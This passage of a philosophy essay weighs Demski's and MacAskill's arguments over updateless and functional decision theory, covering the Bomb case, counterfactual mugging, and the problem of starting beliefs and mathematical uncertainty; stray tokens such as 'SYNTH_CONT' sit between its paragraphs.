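Demski defends taking Left by comparing policies using the starting probabilities. A policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking Left leads to burning to death in one case in a trillion trillion and otherwise costs nothing. Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars, and people routinely accept much greater risks of death to save much less than $100. Demski also thinks a description of a decision problem should include how agents come to be in it, and people who would take Left almost never face the bomb.

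*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (August 2025) similarly replies to MacAskill by stressing that the predictor and the agent depend on the same decision procedure. That is a good reason to expect the forecast to match the choice, but it is less helpful to someone who can see the bomb and is about to take Left, because she is in the rare case where they don't match.

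Demski compares the woman facing the bomb to a gambler who made an excellent bet and complains when it loses. But unlike a gambler who has already lost, she can still avoid the loss by paying $100. Demski has shown that her policy was a good one to have. The dispute is over whether she should carry it out, and it is hard to believe that she should.

The best reply from defenders of UDT is that Guaranteed Payoffs already assumes the answer. The principle also implies that the hitchhiker should refuse to pay and that the chooser should take both transparent boxes, so nobody who accepts UDT would have accepted it. The reply is valid, but MacAskill doesn't need the principle, because most people are more confident that the agent should avoid the bomb than they are in any theory that says otherwise.

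MacAskill's alternative is to use CDT to assess dispositions as well as acts. It might be best to *be* someone who pays drivers and would take Left, even though each of those acts is a mistake. This view explains most of the appeal of updateless policies. It doesn't recommend paying Omega in Nesov's case, where the coin could only have landed tails and you had no earlier chance to become a payer. The July 2026 essay treats this as an objection to the view, but anyone who thinks you should keep your $100 will see it as an advantage.

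### Starting beliefs and limited computation

MacAskill also objects that nobody could carry out the calculations of CDT, EDT or FDT. People use rough rules, and the best procedure for an agent depends on its circumstances and computing power. The problem is especially severe for UDT. Ten yes-or-no observations give 1,024 possible records, and with two acts available after each record, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ policies, a number with 309 digits. Dai says he describes a brute-force search only for simplicity, and a real agent could take shortcuts. The objection shows that agents can only approximate UDT, which is true of most ideal theories.

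A more serious problem is that the agent needs some starting beliefs to approximate from. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the 0.5 in Nesov's sum comes from. You believe heads and tails were equally likely because Omega said the coin was fair, but Omega said in the same speech that it had landed tails. To get $4,950, you have to include the first statement in your starting beliefs and leave out the second.

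To solve this, you have to construct a state of mind that you were never in, which includes the rules of the game but not the result. You can't use your actual beliefs from that morning, because you had no views about Omega at all. In a card game, the rules are clearly distinct from the result, but outside games someone has to decide what counts as part of the rules, and the recommendation can depend on that decision.

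The problem is harder when Omega uses arithmetic instead of a coin. Suppose it asks you for $100 because the product of 678 and 987 is 669,186, and says that it would have given you $10,000 if the product had been 669,168, provided that you were going to pay in the actual case. Before you do the multiplication, you may find the two answers equally likely, so a policy of paying looks worth $4,950 on average. Once you have done it, you know that the second answer was never possible, even though nobody has told you anything new.

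Under UDT, you choose by the beliefs you had before any information arrived, but the theory has no rule for whether the results of your own thinking count as information. If they don't, two people who hear the same offer should act differently if one multiplies faster. If they do, you should choose as though you hadn't done the calculation, but you can't set aside every calculation, because you need some arithmetic to work out what any policy is worth. Dai left this open in 2009 by giving his agent an unexplained "mathematical intuition" for uncertain claims. In his reply to MacAskill, Demski still listed uncertainty about mathematics among the things the clear version of UDT doesn't cover.

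Kant put the free will outside time, and his critics objected that reasoning takes time. UDT leaves the agent in time, but part of that objection still applies. A real agent has always done some thinking before it settles on a policy and will do more afterwards. Until UDT specifies how much of that thinking counts as part of the agent's starting beliefs, its advice can still depend on when the agent works something out.
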